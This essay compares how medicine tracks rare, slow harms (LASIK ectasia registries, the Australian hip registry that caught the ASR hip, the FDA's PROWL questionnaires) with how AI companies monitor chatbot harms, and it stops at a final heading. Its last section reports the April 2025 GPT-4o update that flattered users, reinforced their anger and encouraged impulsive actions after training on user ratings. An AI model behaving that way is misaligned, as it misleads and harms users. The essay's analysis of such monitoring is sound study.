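In 2004 the European Society of Cataract and Refractive Surgeons (ESCRS) began collecting the results of sight-correcting operations, partly because the press in some countries was reporting more patient complaints. With an EU grant, this later became EUREQUO, a registry for both cataract and sight-correcting surgery. *The European registry of quality outcomes for cataract and refractive surgery (EUREQUO)* (Lundström, Manning and colleagues, 2015) describes its first decade. By June 2014, 47 clinics and surgeons in 14 countries had entered 27,339 sight-correcting operations, including LASIK on 11,697 eyes. The registry had a category for ectasia, and the published rate after LASIK was 0%.

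Clinics chose whether to take part. Lundström and colleagues don't know whether the clinics that joined were better than average or just more interested in quality, and they were disappointed that the big high-street chains did not join. ESCRS intended the registry for learning, not supervision, so surgeons can see their own results and each country's averages, but not another surgeon's results. Patient records are anonymous, and only the clinic that operated can trace an entry back to a person, so if a patient with ectasia goes to a different clinic, that clinic has no obvious way to add the diagnosis to the original entry.

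ESCRS ended follow-up at six months because many clinics don't routinely see patients after that, and an optometrist or another doctor often does the later checks.

At the Optical Express rate of 0.055% of eyes, about six of 11,697 eyes would eventually develop ectasia. Under the exponential model of onset used earlier, with a mean of 44.5 months, only 13% of cases appear within six months, or about 0.8 of a case here. The registry therefore had at least a 44% chance of recording none, even if every clinic had examined every patient on the last permitted day.

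The published 0% may not mean zero cases, either. The table of complications rounds to one decimal place, so five cases among 11,697 eyes (0.043%) would appear as 0. Five cases within six months would be compatible with an eventual rate of up to about 0.7%, more than ten times the Optical Express figure. Even if there were no cases, by the rule of three the eventual rate could still be up to 0.2%, nearly four times that figure.

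The registry has since grown, but not in a way that helps detect ectasia. ESCRS's *Annual Report 2020-2021* counts 152,270 sight-correcting operations in all, compared with almost 3.6 million cataract operations. In 2020 and 2021, clinics in only four countries entered sight-correcting operations, including LASIK on 3,174 eyes. Follow-up was 99 days after surgery on average. The chance of seeing at least one case of ectasia among so few eyes in that time is about 12%. The report lists postoperative complications for lens replacement and for laser surgery without a flap, but not for LASIK.

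Surgeons have little reason to fill in forms for a registry that does not supervise them. The IRIS Registry, run by the American Academy of Ophthalmology, avoids much of this work by drawing on the electronic records that eye doctors already keep. Eyewire describes a 2026 study of 48,892 eyes in the registry that had laser surgery either with a flap (LASIK) or without one. Doctors recorded dry eye in about 16% of each group, and in the first month they recorded visual disturbances about 70% less often after LASIK. The researchers also compared pain, but not ectasia. The registry could be used to study ectasia if practices recorded the diagnosis consistently, since 48,892 LASIK eyes would eventually produce about 27 cases.

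### A company's own records

Optical Express enrolled patients automatically. It kept each patient's scans, surgery and later visits in one electronic record, so none of its clinics could opt out. The company operated on 361,848 eyes between January 2007 and April 2011. Steven Schallhorn, who started the study when he was the company's chief medical director, presented the first results in 2016. By then the company knew of ectasia in 199 eyes of 146 patients.

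Most earlier studies had compared a group of failed eyes with a group of healthy ones. This can show that a feature is more common in failed eyes, but not how likely an eye with that feature is to fail. A cohort, a group of patients followed from the operation onwards, can show both. Ophthalmology Times reports the odds ratios from Schallhorn's analysis, which compare the odds of ectasia in eyes with and without each feature. Because ectasia is so rare, these are almost the same as ratios of risks. The last column multiplies each ratio by the overall rate of 0.055%. This gives a rough upper limit on the risk for eyes with the feature, because eyes without it must have a rate slightly below the overall one.

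| Feature before surgery | Odds ratio | Approximate risk per eye, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age under 30 | 2.5 | 0.14% |
| Steep lower half or skewed pattern on the map | 5.2 | 0.29% |
| Either of those patterns and age under 30 | 12.4 | 0.7% |
| Early keratoconus | 20 | 1.1% |
| Early keratoconus and age under 30 | 33 | 1.8% |

Schallhorn called these results preliminary. The maps of healthy eyes came from a random sample of 3,700 eyes treated in 2008, which he assumed were typical of the rest. Surgeons had presumably refused many patients with the worst maps, so the table may understate the risk to an unscreened patient. At the Moran Eye Center, 5.8% of the eyes with suspicious maps developed ectasia. The ratios for abnormal maps also don't help with the many failed eyes in the Optical Express cohort whose maps readers had judged normal.

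The average onset of 44.5 months may be misleading too. At the time of the presentation, the patients had had their surgery between five and a half and almost ten years earlier, or about 90 months on average. If new cases had appeared at a steady rate throughout, the average onset would have been roughly half of that, which is close to what Schallhorn reported. Cases may have still been appearing at the same rate when the count stopped, or most may have appeared in the third and fourth years, in which case the count was nearly complete. We would need the dates of the individual cases to know which pattern is right. If the rate was steady, the exponential model overstates how many cases appear early, and EUREQUO's zero is even less informative.

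Other evidence conflicts on how long after surgery ectasia appears. In *Risk Factors in Post-LASIK Corneal Ectasia*, doctors diagnosed the 42 eyes with ectasia one to five years after surgery, or three years on average. But Evan Schoenberg, a surgeon in Atlanta, told the magazine *EyeWorld* that he gets a referral for ectasia every couple of weeks, and that most of these patients had their surgery more than ten years earlier (Hillman 2021). Some may have lived with worsening sight for years before anyone referred them, and surgeons in the early 2000s accepted patients they would now refuse. Still, a study that ended at five years would miss any of his patients whose ectasia began after that.

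### Counting people who do not come back

Optical Express later published a study of all the harms it recorded after operations between July 2014 and June 2016. Schallhorn, Schallhorn and colleagues (2019), in *Incidence of Intraoperative and Early Postoperative Adverse Events in a Large Cohort*, describe a recording system designed to make harms hard to omit. Staff had to state whether an adverse event had occurred before they could close the record of a visit. They could choose an event from a list or write in one that wasn't listed. When another clinic treated a complication, Optical Express paid the bill and added the event to the patient's record.

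The company found ectasia in eight of 61,833 LASIK eyes, or 0.013%, less than a quarter of its earlier rate. But only 20% of patients attended a visit at 12 months or later, and the average follow-up was 4.4 months. Schallhorn and colleagues warn that this is too short to measure the rate of ectasia, and say they included the eight eyes only for completeness.

The estimated rate depends on what we assume about patients who stopped coming. Dividing eight cases by 61,833 eyes gives 0.013%, but this assumes that everyone who stopped coming was healthy. We can instead count only the time for which the company observed each eye. At an average of 4.4 months, 61,833 eyes give about 22,700 years of observation. Eight cases in that time make 0.035% a year, or about 0.18% over five years if the rate stays the same. This assumes that the people who left had the same risk as those who stayed. The result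 is probably too high, because patients whose sight is getting worse have more reason to come back.

Registries of artificial joints usually handle this with the Kaplan–Meier method, which recalculates the risk each time a failure occurs, using only the people still under observation. Suppose a clinic operates on 1,000 eyes and one develops ectasia in the first year. Only 500 remain under observation in the second year, and one of those develops it. The share without ectasia after two years is 0.999 × 0.998, or 99.7%, so the estimated risk is 0.3%, compared with 0.2% from a simple count of two in 1,000. The method still assumes that people who leave have the same risk as those who stay. A clinic could test that by tracing a random sample of the missing patients, but for a harm as rare as ectasia the sample would have to be very large. If the clinic traced 300 and none had ectasia, that would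 only rule out a rate above 1%.

### Why the published rates have fallen

The highest rate here comes from a surgeon in Rome who operated on 4,027 eyes between 1999 and 2003. The most recent large series from outside Optical Express is *Incidence and Clinical Characteristics of Post LASIK Ectasia* (Bohač, Končarević and colleagues, 2018), which reviewed 30,167 eyes treated between 2007 and 2015.

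| Series | Years of surgery | Eyes | Eyes with ectasia | Follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One surgeon in Rome | 1999–2003 | 4,027 | 23 (0.57%) | At least 7 years |
| Moran Eye Center | 2007–2009 | 1,992 | 5 (0.25%) | About 4 years |
| Optical Express | 2007–2011 | 361,848 | 199 (0.055%) | Up to 5–10 years, if patients returned |
| Bohač and colleagues | 2007–2015 | 30,167 | 10 (0.033%) | 2–8 years, with some patients lost |
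| Optical Express | 2014–2016 | 61,833 | 8 (0.013%) | 4.4 months on average |

Surgeons tend to credit better screening. Schoenberg points to risk scores and to scanners that show the back of the cornea. Maria Jose Cosentino, a surgeon in Buenos Aires whom Hillman also interviewed, adds that people who need strong corrections now have alternatives that don't weaken the cornea. For example, Schoenberg would usually suggest an implanted lens to someone who needs a correction of 9 dioptres, although the laser's label allows LASIK at that strength.

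In Rome, 16 of 2,004 patients developed ectasia, ten times the proportion in the first Optical Express cohort. That difference is too large to be due to chance. Length of follow-up doesn't explain it either, because under the exponential model about 85% of cases would have appeared within the time available to each study, if patients kept coming back.

Many of them probably didn't. Optical Express could plausibly have missed half the cases, but attendance alone would explain the gap only if it had missed nine out of ten, which is hard to believe. The Rome figure may also be too high. Few surgeons follow every patient for seven years, and if patients with shorter records dropped out of the database, failed eyes would make up too large a share of those left.

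The operations also differed. In Rome, patients treated before March 2001 needed an average correction of 14 dioptres, and even the later ones averaged 5.5. In some eyes, the surgeon planned to leave as little as 240 microns of cornea under the flap. Patients at Optical Express averaged only about 2 dioptres of short sight, so their surgeons removed much less tissue. Part of the improvement therefore came from doing milder operations, regardless of screening.

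The Moran study gives the best evidence for screening itself, because it compares eyes treated in the same place and followed for the same time. Refusing everyone with a suspicious map would have cut the study's failure rate from 0.25% to about 0.05%, almost exactly the Optical Express figure, though the lower rate is based on a single failed eye.

Most of the tenfold fall between Rome and the first Optical Express cohort is therefore probably real. The later falls are much less convincing. Using the exponential model to correct Bohač and colleagues' rate for cases still to come raises it from 0.033% to about 0.047%, and they warn that the true figure could be higher. Follow-up that was too short can explain the drop to 0.013% at Optical Express.

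The Bohač series also suggests that screening has limits. About 15% of the eyes had risk factors similar to those of the eyes that developed ectasia. Nine of these 4,506 eyes developed it (0.2%), compared with one of the other 25,661. Excluding all 4,506 from surgery would have excluded about 500 healthy eyes for each case prevented. The same model of mechanical blade cut the flaps in all ten eyes that developed ectasia, but this would be evidence against the blade only if it had cut a much smaller share of the flaps in healthy eyes.

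A study can run for many years and still follow some patients only briefly. An audit of LASIK in Singapore, published in 2010, covered 37,932 eyes over ten years. Patients who had surgery in the last year could be followed for at most a year. If operations were spread evenly over the ten years and every patient kept coming back, the exponential model implies that about a third of the eventual cases would have appeared only after the audit ended.

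### A registry that caught a failing hip

The Australian Orthopaedic Association runs a federally funded registry of joint replacements, the AOANJRR. Its *Annual Report 2010* covers operations from September 1999. The registry records the make of each patient's artificial joint and any later revision, an operation to replace or remove part of the joint. A revision counts against the original joint even if a different surgeon performs it, so the registry doesn't depend on patients returning to their first surgeon.

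Registry follow-up also has no fixed end date. *Seventeen-year outcomes for a contemporary total hip resurfacing prosthesis in Australia* uses the registry's data up to the end of 2023 and reports that 94% of hips with one make of prosthesis had not needed a revision after 17 years.

The registry's best-known success concerns the ASR hip, made by DePuy, a part of Johnson & Johnson. One version was for resurfacing, in which the surgeon caps the ball of the hip joint with metal. The other was for conventional replacement, in which the surgeon removes the ball and puts in a new one. Both versions had a metal ball moving in a metal socket. The surfaces could wear unusually fast and shed particles of cobalt and chromium, which inflamed and sometimes destroyed nearby bone and tissue. *What is happening with hip replacement?* (Graves, 2011) reports that Australian rules did not require clinical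 evidence that a new hip was safe or effective before surgeons could use it.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2003–2004 | DePuy introduces the two versions in Australia |
| 2006 | The registry publishes concerns about the resurfacing version |
| September 2007 | The registry tells the regulator that the resurfacing version is an outlier, with more than twice the revision rate of its competitors |
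| May–June 2008 | The regulator's expert group reviews the data and supports extra training for surgeons |
| September 2008 | The registry reports that the conventional version is an outlier too |
| December 2009 | DePuy withdraws both versions in Australia |
| August 2010 | DePuy recalls both versions worldwide after receiving data from the registry for England and Wales |

About 93,000 people worldwide had received an ASR hip, including about 5,500 Australians. By six years after surgery, 13.6% of patients with the conventional version and 11.1% of those with the resurfacing version had needed a revision. From 18 months onwards, the conventional version failed at almost five times the rate of the hips it was compared with.

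Parliament of Australia's *High revision rates*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry, shows how long the registry's warning took to have an effect. The regulator asked again for the 2007 data in February 2008, and its experts did not review them until that May. They thought the high revision rate might be because the device was difficult to implant. DePuy then refused to supply the resurfacing version to surgeons who had not had extra training, and sales fell sharply because many surgeons were reluctant to do the training. The expert group did not meet between June 2008 and December 2009. One patient who gave evidence to the inquiry received a resurfacing hip in November 2008, 14 months after the registry identified the device as an outlier.

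The inquiry's report also quotes five-year Australian rates of 7.8% for the conventional version and 10.9% for resurfacing, taken from DePuy's own guide to the recall. These are hard to reconcile with the six-year rates, because the conventional figure would have had to rise by almost six percentage points in one year. The guide may list the two five-year figures the wrong way round.

Graves, who directed the registry, cites the case as proof that Australia monitors artificial joints very effectively. He had an interest in saying so, but DePuy did withdraw the hip in Australia eight months before the rest of the world. The hip's failures were easier to detect than ectasia after LASIK would be. More than one ASR hip in ten failed within six years, and surgeons were using other makes that failed less often. Ectasia affects fewer than one eye in a thousand, and detecting a doubling of the rate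 between two lasers would take the roughly 30,000 patients per group calculated earlier. US surgeons perform enough operations to supply that many patients, but someone would still have to find the failures years later.

A LASIK registry could find failures the way the hip registry does, by looking for a later treatment. It could check for corneal transplants, which hospitals record, but only eight of the 23 failed eyes in Rome needed one, and the other patients managed with glasses or contact lenses. Checking for cross-linking, which stiffens the cornea with riboflavin and ultraviolet light, would probably reveal more cases, since doctors now use it to stop ectasia before a transplant becomes necessary. Matching LASIK patients with records of both treatments would still miss mild cases, but it would not require anyone to return to the clinic that operated.

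### What could serve as a registry for AI

No public registry seems to enrol chatbot users and follow them for years. The nearest equivalent is an AI company's log of its users' conversations. Like the records at Optical Express, it includes everyone automatically and belongs to the company whose product is being examined.

Reading those conversations would invade people's privacy, so Anthropic built Clio, a system that summarises them in bulk (Tamkin, McCain et al., *Clio*, 2024). A language model first extracts a few features of each conversation, such as its topic. Software then groups similar conversations, and the model writes a description of each group that leaves out personal details. Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on artificial conversations whose topics the researchers already knew.

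To protect privacy, Clio discards groups that contain too few people, which could hide a harm that affects only a handful of users in a million. Because Clio groups conversations rather than people, a user who becomes a little more dependent on a chatbot each week could appear in dozens of groups without standing out in any of them.

Anthropic's researchers have since used similar methods to look for particular harms. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs about reality in roughly one conversation in 1,300. This rate is based on how risky a conversation looked, and the researchers could not see whether the user was later harmed.

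In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. They could be the same people every week, or a different group each time, in which case more than 3% of regular users would show such signs over a year. We also can't tell from a weekly rate who was already ill before using ChatGPT. To find out, OpenAI would have to start with users who showed no signs, link each account's conversations over months or years, and count the new cases.

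How long it can do that depends on how long it keeps the data. Under a policy it announced in August 2025, Anthropic keeps consumers' conversations for up to five years if users let it train models on them, and for 30 days if they don't. If a harm developed as slowly as ectasia does under the exponential model, about 74% of cases would appear within five years and 2% within 30 days. Users who agree to longer storage also select themselves, as EUREQUO's clinics did, and people who discuss their most private problems with a chatbot may be less likely to agree.

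A chatbot company can't learn from its logs why somebody stopped using the product. The person may have lost interest, moved to a competitor or gone into hospital. Researchers can learn about users' lives outside the chatbot only by recruiting users and asking them, or by finding them in other records.

The studies that recruited users have been short. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for 28 days. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. Participants chose how much to use it, so the loneliness may have led to the heavy use. A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (OpenAI and collaborators, 2025), followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months, but only through their use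 of the product. Even if researchers had followed the 981 people for years, they could have expected only about one case of a harm that affects one user in a thousand, with a 37% chance of seeing none.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the Danish economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used a method closer to the hip registry's. They surveyed about 25,000 workers on their chatbot use and matched the answers with official records of pay and working hours. About two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on either, and could rule out average effects of more than about 2%. The workers didn't need a second interview, because employers and tax offices were already recording the outcome. A health study could match users with hospital admissions in the same way, although an average can hide serious harm to a small number of people.

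### Use that leaves no central log

Some AI use never reaches the developer's records. When people download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, the developer has no list of users and no conversations to analyse. The number of downloads is a poor denominator for harm rates, because one download may serve one student or a company with a million customers, and people also pass on altered copies under other names. Some business customers of closed models also have contracts under which the developer doesn't store their conversations.

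Companies that run open-weight models for other people have partial records. In 2025, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, published an analysis of traffic totaling more than 100 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). By late that year, open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic, and roughly half of their use was role-play. Role-play could plausibly lead to emotional dependence, so it matters that nobody is following the users. However, OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, and its records don't cover models that people run at home.

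For these models it makes more sense to enrol people than products. Researchers running a long-term health survey could ask participants every year which AI systems they use and how often, and compare their later health with that of people who use none. This would cover downloaded models and several companies' chatbots at once. But people may not know which model an app uses, and few will remember what they used three years ago.

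### Who controls the records

Four of the six researchers in the 2014–2016 study worked for Optical Express, and a fifth chaired its medical advisory board. The researchers acknowledged that their data could show little about ectasia, but outsiders still have to trust the company's account of which patients came back and what staff recorded. By contrast, DePuy, which made the ASR hip, did not own the registry that tracked it, and an independent group of surgeons reviewed each suspected outlier before the registry named it.

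AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators access. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, would have access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

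If their access extends to usage data, evaluators like these could check how a company counts harms, for instance by grading a sample of conversations or asking what happened to accounts that became inactive. METR works with both companies, so it could also point out where their definitions differ. But six people can't follow millions of users, and an evaluator can't recover conversations that the company has already deleted. Unlike a bank examiner, METR has no legal right of access, so it can continue only as long as the company consents. Legislation has secured the Australian hip registry's funding since 2009, and the registry had been collecting data for about seven years when it first published concerns about the ASR.

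## Finding harms that nobody defined in advance

A clinic can follow every patient for years and still miss a harm that its forms have no place to record. In approval trials, researchers judge a LASIK laser largely by how well patients read an eye chart. Someone who reads the 20/20 line but sees a starburst around every headlight, or whose eyes hurt all day, counts as a success.

The researchers did record some of these complaints. Matt Kotsovolos, a former patient, told an FDA hearing in 2008 that a review of the approval summaries for 12 lasers showed that roughly 20% of patients had worse dry eye or night vision six months after surgery. According to CRSToday's *Public Comment on LASIK*, he objected that manufacturers could classify these problems as symptoms instead of complications. The distinction still matters because none of the four safety limits in the trial of Alcon's laser, which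 the FDA approved in 2025, mentions halos, dryness or pain. A laser could cause milder forms of all three in many patients and still meet the limits.

### The hearing in 2008

Unhappy patients set up websites and petitioned the FDA. The complaints that led FDA staff to review LASIK in 2006 included four citizen petitions, which are formal requests that anyone can make to the agency, according to Ophthalmology Times. On 25 April 2008 the agency's advisory panel on eye devices met in Gaithersburg, Maryland, to hear from patients and surgeons.

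Kotsovolos had been chief financial officer of Duke University's eye centre. His operation in 2006 left him with 20/20 vision but two years of constant eye pain. David Shell, an engineer who had LASIK in 1998, described constant pain and double vision, and asked the FDA to reclassify dry eye and poor visual quality as serious complications. Dean Kantis still had double vision and halos after nine years, but said his surgeon had called the operation a success. According to Dry Eye Zone (2008), a patient advocate's blog, one of the morning's strongest messages was that patients considered these problems serious and doctors did not.

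The surgeons presented much more favourable figures. Healio's *FDA panel scrutinizes LASIK safety data* (2008) reports that Kerry Solomon had reviewed the published research and found that 95.4% of patients were satisfied. Eric Donnenfeld, whose review covered more than 32,000 eyes, said that 32% of patients had dry eye before LASIK and 35% had it after, and that severe cases were extremely rare. David Tanzer of the US Navy knew of only one person who had medically retired from the military because of laser eye surgery, a rate of 0.009%. Some patients also spoke in favour, including Courtney Henrichs, quadriplegic since a skiing accident, who no longer had to rely on other people to put on and clean her glasses.

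Both accounts could be accurate. A patient who no longer needs glasses may be satisfied and still see halos, and few people leave the military because of sore eyes. Donnenfeld's figures could mean that 3% of patients developed dry eye, or that 20% developed it while 17% recovered from it.

Both sides also relied on self-selected patients. Edward Boshnick, an optometrist who had treated several hundred patients after LASIK, acknowledged that he didn't see those who were happy with the surgery. Glen Hagele, who ran a patient information service, reported that only 0.9% of 462 patients had a worse quality of life than they expected, but more than two-thirds of the 1,800 people who received his survey did not answer.

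CRSToday reports that the panel rejected a moratorium on LASIK. It recommended that labels explain how often side effects occur and how severe they can be, and include photographs of halos, starbursts and glare. The FDA later urged clinics in SightNet, a network for sharing concerns about eye devices, to report halos, glare, night vision problems and dry eye.

Stephen Slade, a Houston surgeon and a consultant to several manufacturers, wrote in CRSToday that as he listened to the patients testify, he could think only as a doctor and wanted to see their charts. He welcomed the FDA's planned quality-of-life study, but predicted that even with thousands of patients, it would probably not include anyone as badly affected as those who had testified.

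### Asking every patient the same questions

The FDA launched that study, the LASIK Quality of Life Collaboration Project, in October 2009 with the National Eye Institute and the Department of Defense. Several speakers at the hearing had objected to a plan that involved two societies of eye surgeons. According to Wilkinson's *Introduction to the LASIK Quality of Life Collaboration Project*, government researchers eventually wrote the protocols and the questionnaire themselves. The societies only nominated experts to a review committee, which also included two people who had had LASIK.

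The researchers drew their topics from published studies, media coverage and citizens' reports. They took questions from existing questionnaires where they could, and wrote new ones for complaints that none of them covered. People use words like "halo" and "glare" loosely, so the researchers defined each symptom and showed photographs of it at different levels of severity. Patients answered online before and after surgery, and their surgeons could not see the answers.

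*Symptoms and Satisfaction of Patients in the Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Eydelman et al., 2017) reports the results of the two PROWL (Patient-Reported Outcomes With LASIK) studies, which used this questionnaire between 2011 and 2014. Of the 574 people who enrolled, 534 had LASIK.

| | PROWL-1 | PROWL-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 262 Navy personnel at one centre | 312 civilians at five centres |
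| Last questionnaire | 6 months | 3 months |
| Normal dry-eye score before surgery | 55% | 44% |
| Normal dry-eye score at 3 months | 66% | 65% |
| New visual symptoms at 3 months, among people with none before | 43% | 46% |

Visual symptoms and dry eye both became less common overall after surgery. But among people who had no double images, glare, halos or starbursts before surgery, almost half had at least one of them three months later. About 28% of people with normal dry-eye scores before surgery had developed dry-eye symptoms by then.

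The 43% and 46% apply only to people who started without visual symptoms. The confidence intervals imply that each study had about 60 to 65 such people, so roughly one in ten of all participants went from no symptoms to some. That figure excludes people who already had one symptom and developed another.

Between 1% and 4% of participants were dissatisfied with their vision, and 1% to 2% with the surgery. ESCRS's *FDA releases LASIK patient survey, warns of large numbers of dissatisfied patients* reports that only one patient of 484 lost two lines on the eye chart. These results don't settle whether Slade was right about the worst cases. If one patient in 1,000 suffered as badly as those who testified, a study of 534 would have had only a 41% chance of including such a patient.

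Patients also reported more symptoms on the questionnaire than to their doctors. Seminara, in *Postoperative Symptoms and Satisfaction With LASIK Surgery*, reports that the researchers concluded the usual methods may underestimate symptoms by a factor of two to four. If 25% of patients have a symptom, their doctors may record it in only 6% to 13%. Three FDA officials suggest in Review of Cornea & Contact Lenses that some patients want to make a good impression on the person treating them, and answer more freely when they feel anonymous. A trial that relies on what patients mention at their appointments can therefore miss most cases of a common problem, even if every patient attends.

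### Fewer halos overall, but new ones for some

Alcon's trial of the laser approved in 2025 ran from 2020 to 2022 and used the PROWL questionnaire. The share of patients with at least one of the four visual symptoms fell from 78% before surgery to 35% at 12 months. But among patients who had no halos before surgery, 32% had them at three months and 10% at 12 months. The table, calculated from the FDA summary, divides patients by whether they saw halos before and after surgery.

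| | Patients at 3 months | Patients at 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halos before surgery but not now | 45 | 58 |
| Halos before surgery and now | 44 | 32 |
| No halos before surgery but halos now | 24 | 7 |
| No halos before surgery or now | 51 | 65 |

Halos became less common overall, but a third of the patients who had none before surgery had them three months later, so a manufacturer and a critic could each truthfully cite a finding that suited them. The figure for new halos is more useful to someone who sees none now, along with the fact that most of these halos had gone by 12 months. New starbursts were more persistent. Of the patients without them before surgery, 11 of 57 had them at three months and 8 of 55 at 12 months.

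The fall from 78% to 35% probably overstates the benefit. The researchers counted a symptom as present if patients had it either with or without their glasses, and a short-sighted person who takes off their glasses sees a blur around every light. A fairer measure compares patients' vision with glasses or contact lenses before surgery to their unaided vision afterwards. On that basis, the share of patients with a very or extremely bothersome symptom fell from 13.2% to 0.6%, so most of those who had been badly affected improved.

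The figures for new halos need similar caution, because some people's answers would have changed even without surgery and the trial had no untreated group.

Alcon's trial also shows how much staff records and patients' answers can differ. Over the year, staff recorded dry eye as an adverse event in three eyes, so in at most three patients. On the questionnaire, 11 patients with normal scores before surgery had symptoms at three months. Eight were mild cases, which may be why nobody reported them, but two were severe.

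According to *Comparison of Zeiss MEL90 and Alcon WaveLight EX500 Excimer Lasers*, earlier EX500 studies put "none" and "mild" symptoms in the same category, so a patient who went from no halos to mild ones would have appeared unchanged. Zeiss used the PROWL questionnaire in its MEL90 trials and found halos at six months in 13.6% of short-sighted patients who had none before surgery.

Even PROWL can miss or understate eye pain. The FDA has approved a shorter version as a standard tool for device trials, but it covers only the four visual symptoms and satisfaction with vision. The full version includes a question about painful or sore eyes, one of eight dry-eye questions listed in FDA's *Items included in the PROWL Questionnaire*. If all eight count equally, someone whose only symptom was constant pain would score 12.5 out of 100, on the border between the ranges Alcon's trial treated as normal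 (up to 12) and mild (13 to 22).

### Pain from damaged nerves

Cutting the flap severs nerves in the cornea. In some patients, the nerves then keep producing pain even when nothing is irritating the surface of the eye. Doctors call this neuropathic corneal pain and consider it chronic after three months. It is easy to mistake for dry eye because patients with either condition describe burning, grittiness and discomfort. *Chronic dry eye symptoms after LASIK* points to growing evidence that many complaints of dryness after the operation are better understood as pain.

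In *Corneal Sensory Changes and Nerve Plexus Abnormalities in Chronic Neuropathic Ocular Pain*, Vázquez, Blanco-Vázquez and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to distinguish neuropathic pain from dry eye by comparing 34 LASIK patients who had both with 25 who had only dry eye and 30 without symptoms. After numbing drops, the corneas of patients with neuropathic pain remained more sensitive to touch than those of patients with dry eye alone. These corneas also had fewer nerves and more microneuromas, which are small abnormal growths of nerve tissue. More of the patients with neuropathic pain had signs of anxiety or depression, but the researchers examined everyone at a single point in time, so they couldn't tell whether the distress had come before the pain.

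*Comparison of clinical characteristics of post-refractive surgery-related and post-herpetic neuropathic corneal pain* describes 16 patients with neuropathic pain after sight-correcting surgery, 13 of whom had had LASIK. A comparison of selected groups like this one cannot show how common the condition is, and neither can a case series.

*Long-Term Evolution of Chronic Neuropathic Ocular Pain and Dry Eye* cites earlier estimates that up to 50% of LASIK patients have dry-eye symptoms at six months and 0.8% after a year. The 0.8% figure covers dry-eye symptoms in general, so it is not an estimate of lasting pain. It is also hard to reconcile with Alcon's trial, where 5.5% of patients had moderate or severe scores at 12 months.

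Alcon's staff recorded no cases of eye pain as an adverse event among 168 patients. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1.8%, and the dry-eye records suggest staff could have missed some cases. Neuropathic pain could therefore be as rare as ectasia or more than 20 times as common.

Prospective research should eventually give a better answer. Healio's *Preoperative risk factors may help predict persistent eye pain after refractive surgery* (2024) describes a study in which Jason Betz and colleagues followed 109 people who had laser surgery with or without a flap. About 7% had eye pain before surgery and 72% had it the day after. The researchers defined pain as persistent if a patient rated it at least 3 at both three and six months. Four things predicted persistent pain: eye pain before surgery, more intense pain on the first day, symptoms of depression before surgery,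 and use of oral allergy medicine.

A surgeon could ask about three of these before deciding whether to operate. The fourth, pain on the first day, could only identify patients who need closer follow-up. Because the study had so few patients, the predictors need confirmation in a larger group, and the researchers had complete data on 280 people by October 2024. More than 90% of the original patients were at least somewhat satisfied with their vision at both visits, so asking about satisfaction with vision is a poor way to find people in pain.

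### The deaths raised at the hearing

Two families told the 2008 panel about relatives who had died by suicide after LASIK. Colin Dorrian died six years after his operation, and Amanda Campbell's husband, a police officer, died a few months before the hearing. According to their families, both men left letters that mentioned problems with their eyes, and neither had a history of mental illness.

Jennifer Morse, a psychiatrist who had studied Navy patients and spoke in favour of LASIK, said that no studies supported the claim that the surgery causes depression. She added that depression rarely has a single cause.

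The letters are evidence that eye problems contributed to these two men's distress, and lasting pain is a plausible reason. But they can't show that suicide is more common after LASIK. Roughly one American in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, so we would expect some 400 deaths a year among the about four million people treated by 2006, even if the surgery had no effect. A 10% increase would add 40 deaths a year, which nobody could detect from individual reports.

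Diana Zuckerman, an epidemiologist by training, asked the panel for research on suicide rates. Such a study would need to match surgical records with death records and compare the patients with similar people who had not had LASIK. The PROWL studies were far too small and short to make that comparison. The FDA's summary for the 2025 laser lists a "potential risk of psychological harm" but doesn't give a rate or establish a cause.

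### A ChatGPT update that users liked

AI companies can also overlook a harm that their tests don't measure. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them when it shouldn't. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. But none of the company's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

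OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April staff could see something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Before its release, the update did well on automated tests of its general behaviour and of skills such as mathematics and coding. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concern, and later called this the wrong decision.

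User approval was a worse guide here than patient satisfaction was in LASIK. Satisfied patients may not mention halos, but many people enjoy flattery, so a more sycophantic model can get higher ratings. A larger trial with the same ratings would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The ratings probably also helped cause the problem. When training the update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

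OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over bad behaviour even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It caught this failure within days partly because flattery is visible in a single reply. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A version that made users slightly more dependent each month would be much harder to notice that quickly.

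### Estimating distress among ChatGPT users

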